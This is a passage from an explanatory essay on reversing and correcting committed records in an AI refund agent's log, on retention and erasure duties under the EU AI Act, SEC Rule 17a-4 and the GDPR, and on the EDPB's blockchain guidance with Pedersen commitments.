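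The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone can build a power of reversal that works only against thieves. Three cases cannot settle that, but they show which reversals are practical. The DAO and Cetus reversals targeted particular accounts whose money was still on the chain. Flow's first plan would have affected everyone, and it failed because other networks had already acted on Flow's transactions.

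Reversing a decision depends on timing as much as on authority. The DAO's lock-up period left time for a rescue, but Sui's validators could not reach the 60 million dollars that had already left the network. For large refunds, the shop could therefore wait a day before the commit point, so that it could stop a mistake without any power over the customer's account. Honest customers would also have to wait.

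A sensible rule would state who may order a reversal after the commit point, on what grounds and until when. For example, a cardholder can dispute a card payment only within a fixed period, so the recipient knows when the risk of reversal ends.

### Correcting the effect with a new entry

Compensation is a compromise that both sides can often accept, because it leaves the original entry in place. Suppose the customer was entitled to 24 euros but received 240.

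| Entry | Content | Refund owed | Refund paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund for order 42 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | Correction of entry 1: customer owes 216 | 24 | 240 |
| 3 | Customer repays 216 | 24 | 24 |

An auditor can see the mistake, its correction and the time between them. Entries 2 and 3 are separate because a correction creates only a claim for repayment. If the customer has spent the money or moved away, there may never be an entry 3, and suing over 216 euros may cost more than it recovers.

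The method also fails when others have acted on the first entry. If the shop wrongly records that the customer committed fraud and shares this with other shops, they may refuse her orders long after the correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* treats rollback of a committed effect as one of six standard ways to intervene in an AI agent's work, but it does not offer a way to remove the record from other companies' systems.

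An employee can also disguise an improper reversal as a correction. Anyone who can enter "customer owes 216" can cancel a valid refund without changing any earlier entry. A correction therefore needs at least as much approval as the original decision.

Finally, the method keeps the mistake on record permanently. The EDPB accepts that a later transaction can sometimes satisfy a person's right to have wrong data corrected, but in other cases the law requires the original data to disappear.

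### Duties to keep and duties to erase

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and users of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Article 12 itself does not require hash chains or witnesses, so a log that its operator can edit may still satisfy it.

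Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokers to keep some records for six years and many others for three. For decades, electronic records had to be in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023, brokers may instead use a system that allows records to be changed or deleted, as long as it keeps a complete audit trail from which they can recreate the originals.

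The GDPR, by contrast, requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and people can often demand deletion earlier. The duties to keep and to delete data mostly apply one after the other, because the right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law requires an organisation to keep the data. The EDPB mentions rules for crypto-asset companies and against money laundering that require records to be kept for at least five years after a business relationship ends. After that, organisations must delete the data. A foreign rule such as 17a-4 does not by itself qualify for this exception to the right to erasure, so a US broker with European customers needs another ground for keeping their data, such as defending legal claims.

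### Deleting data from a log that nobody can edit

The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on blockchains on 7 July 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the draft published in April 2025. The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as an excuse, and warns that an organisation that did not plan for deletion may have to delete a whole blockchain.

In their comments on the draft, Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that this ignores how blockchains work and could hold back innovation. Others complained that the guidelines amount to a ban on public blockchains. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) classed that complaint as a general opinion unrelated to the substance of the guidelines. The EDPB does prefer chains with an authority that controls who takes part, because they make it clearer who is responsible. That control lets the authority organise a deletion, but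 also a rewriting.

The usual solution is to keep personal data in an ordinary database and put only a short cryptographic value on the chain. The EDPB discusses three techniques and accepts none unconditionally.

An organisation can store encrypted data on the chain and later destroy the key, which makes the data unreadable unless someone has copied the key or later breaks the cipher. The EDPB still treats encrypted data as personal data and expects any cipher to become obsolete if the chain lasts indefinitely.

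With a salted hash, only the hash goes on the chain, and the organisation later deletes the off-chain data and the salt. The EDPB counts the hash as personal data too. Its advice is not entirely consistent, because it recommends keyed hashes as proof that data existed but also advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain.

The EDPB is most favourable to perfectly hiding commitments, which reveal nothing about the data even to someone with unlimited computing power. A common design, the Pedersen commitment, represents a record as a number m, chooses a random r and publishes

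c = gᵐ · hʳ

Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which certain calculations are very hard to reverse. For every other record m′ there is some r′ that gives the same c. Once the shop has deleted m and r, c could belong to any record, and the EDPB considers c useless for recovering or recognising the original data.

The same property weakens the commitment as evidence. Anyone who found the number x for which h = gˣ could compute

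r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

and open a commitment to "240" as "24". Finding x is infeasible today, but a large quantum computer could do it. No scheme can both hide a record perfectly and make it impossible, even with unlimited computing power, to open the commitment to a different record. A log's designer has to choose which of the two guarantees should survive a future breakthrough.

For order 42, the shop could store the customer's name, the amount and the reason in its database, and a commitment to them in the log. When the retention period ends, the shop deletes the details and the random number from the database and every backup, and the hash chain remains valid. The shop must also delete or disguise identifiers such as the order number if they could still identify the customer, because the EDPB applies retention limits to identifiers too.

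After erasure, nobody can use the log to prove what the shop decided. That is the purpose of erasure, but a dishonest shop that expects an investigation could also destroy evidence by deleting the random numbers early and claim to be protecting its customers. To prevent the shop from erasing the details alone, an outside party could hold a second, encrypted copy until the retention period ends. The customer then has to trust that party to delete its copy on time.
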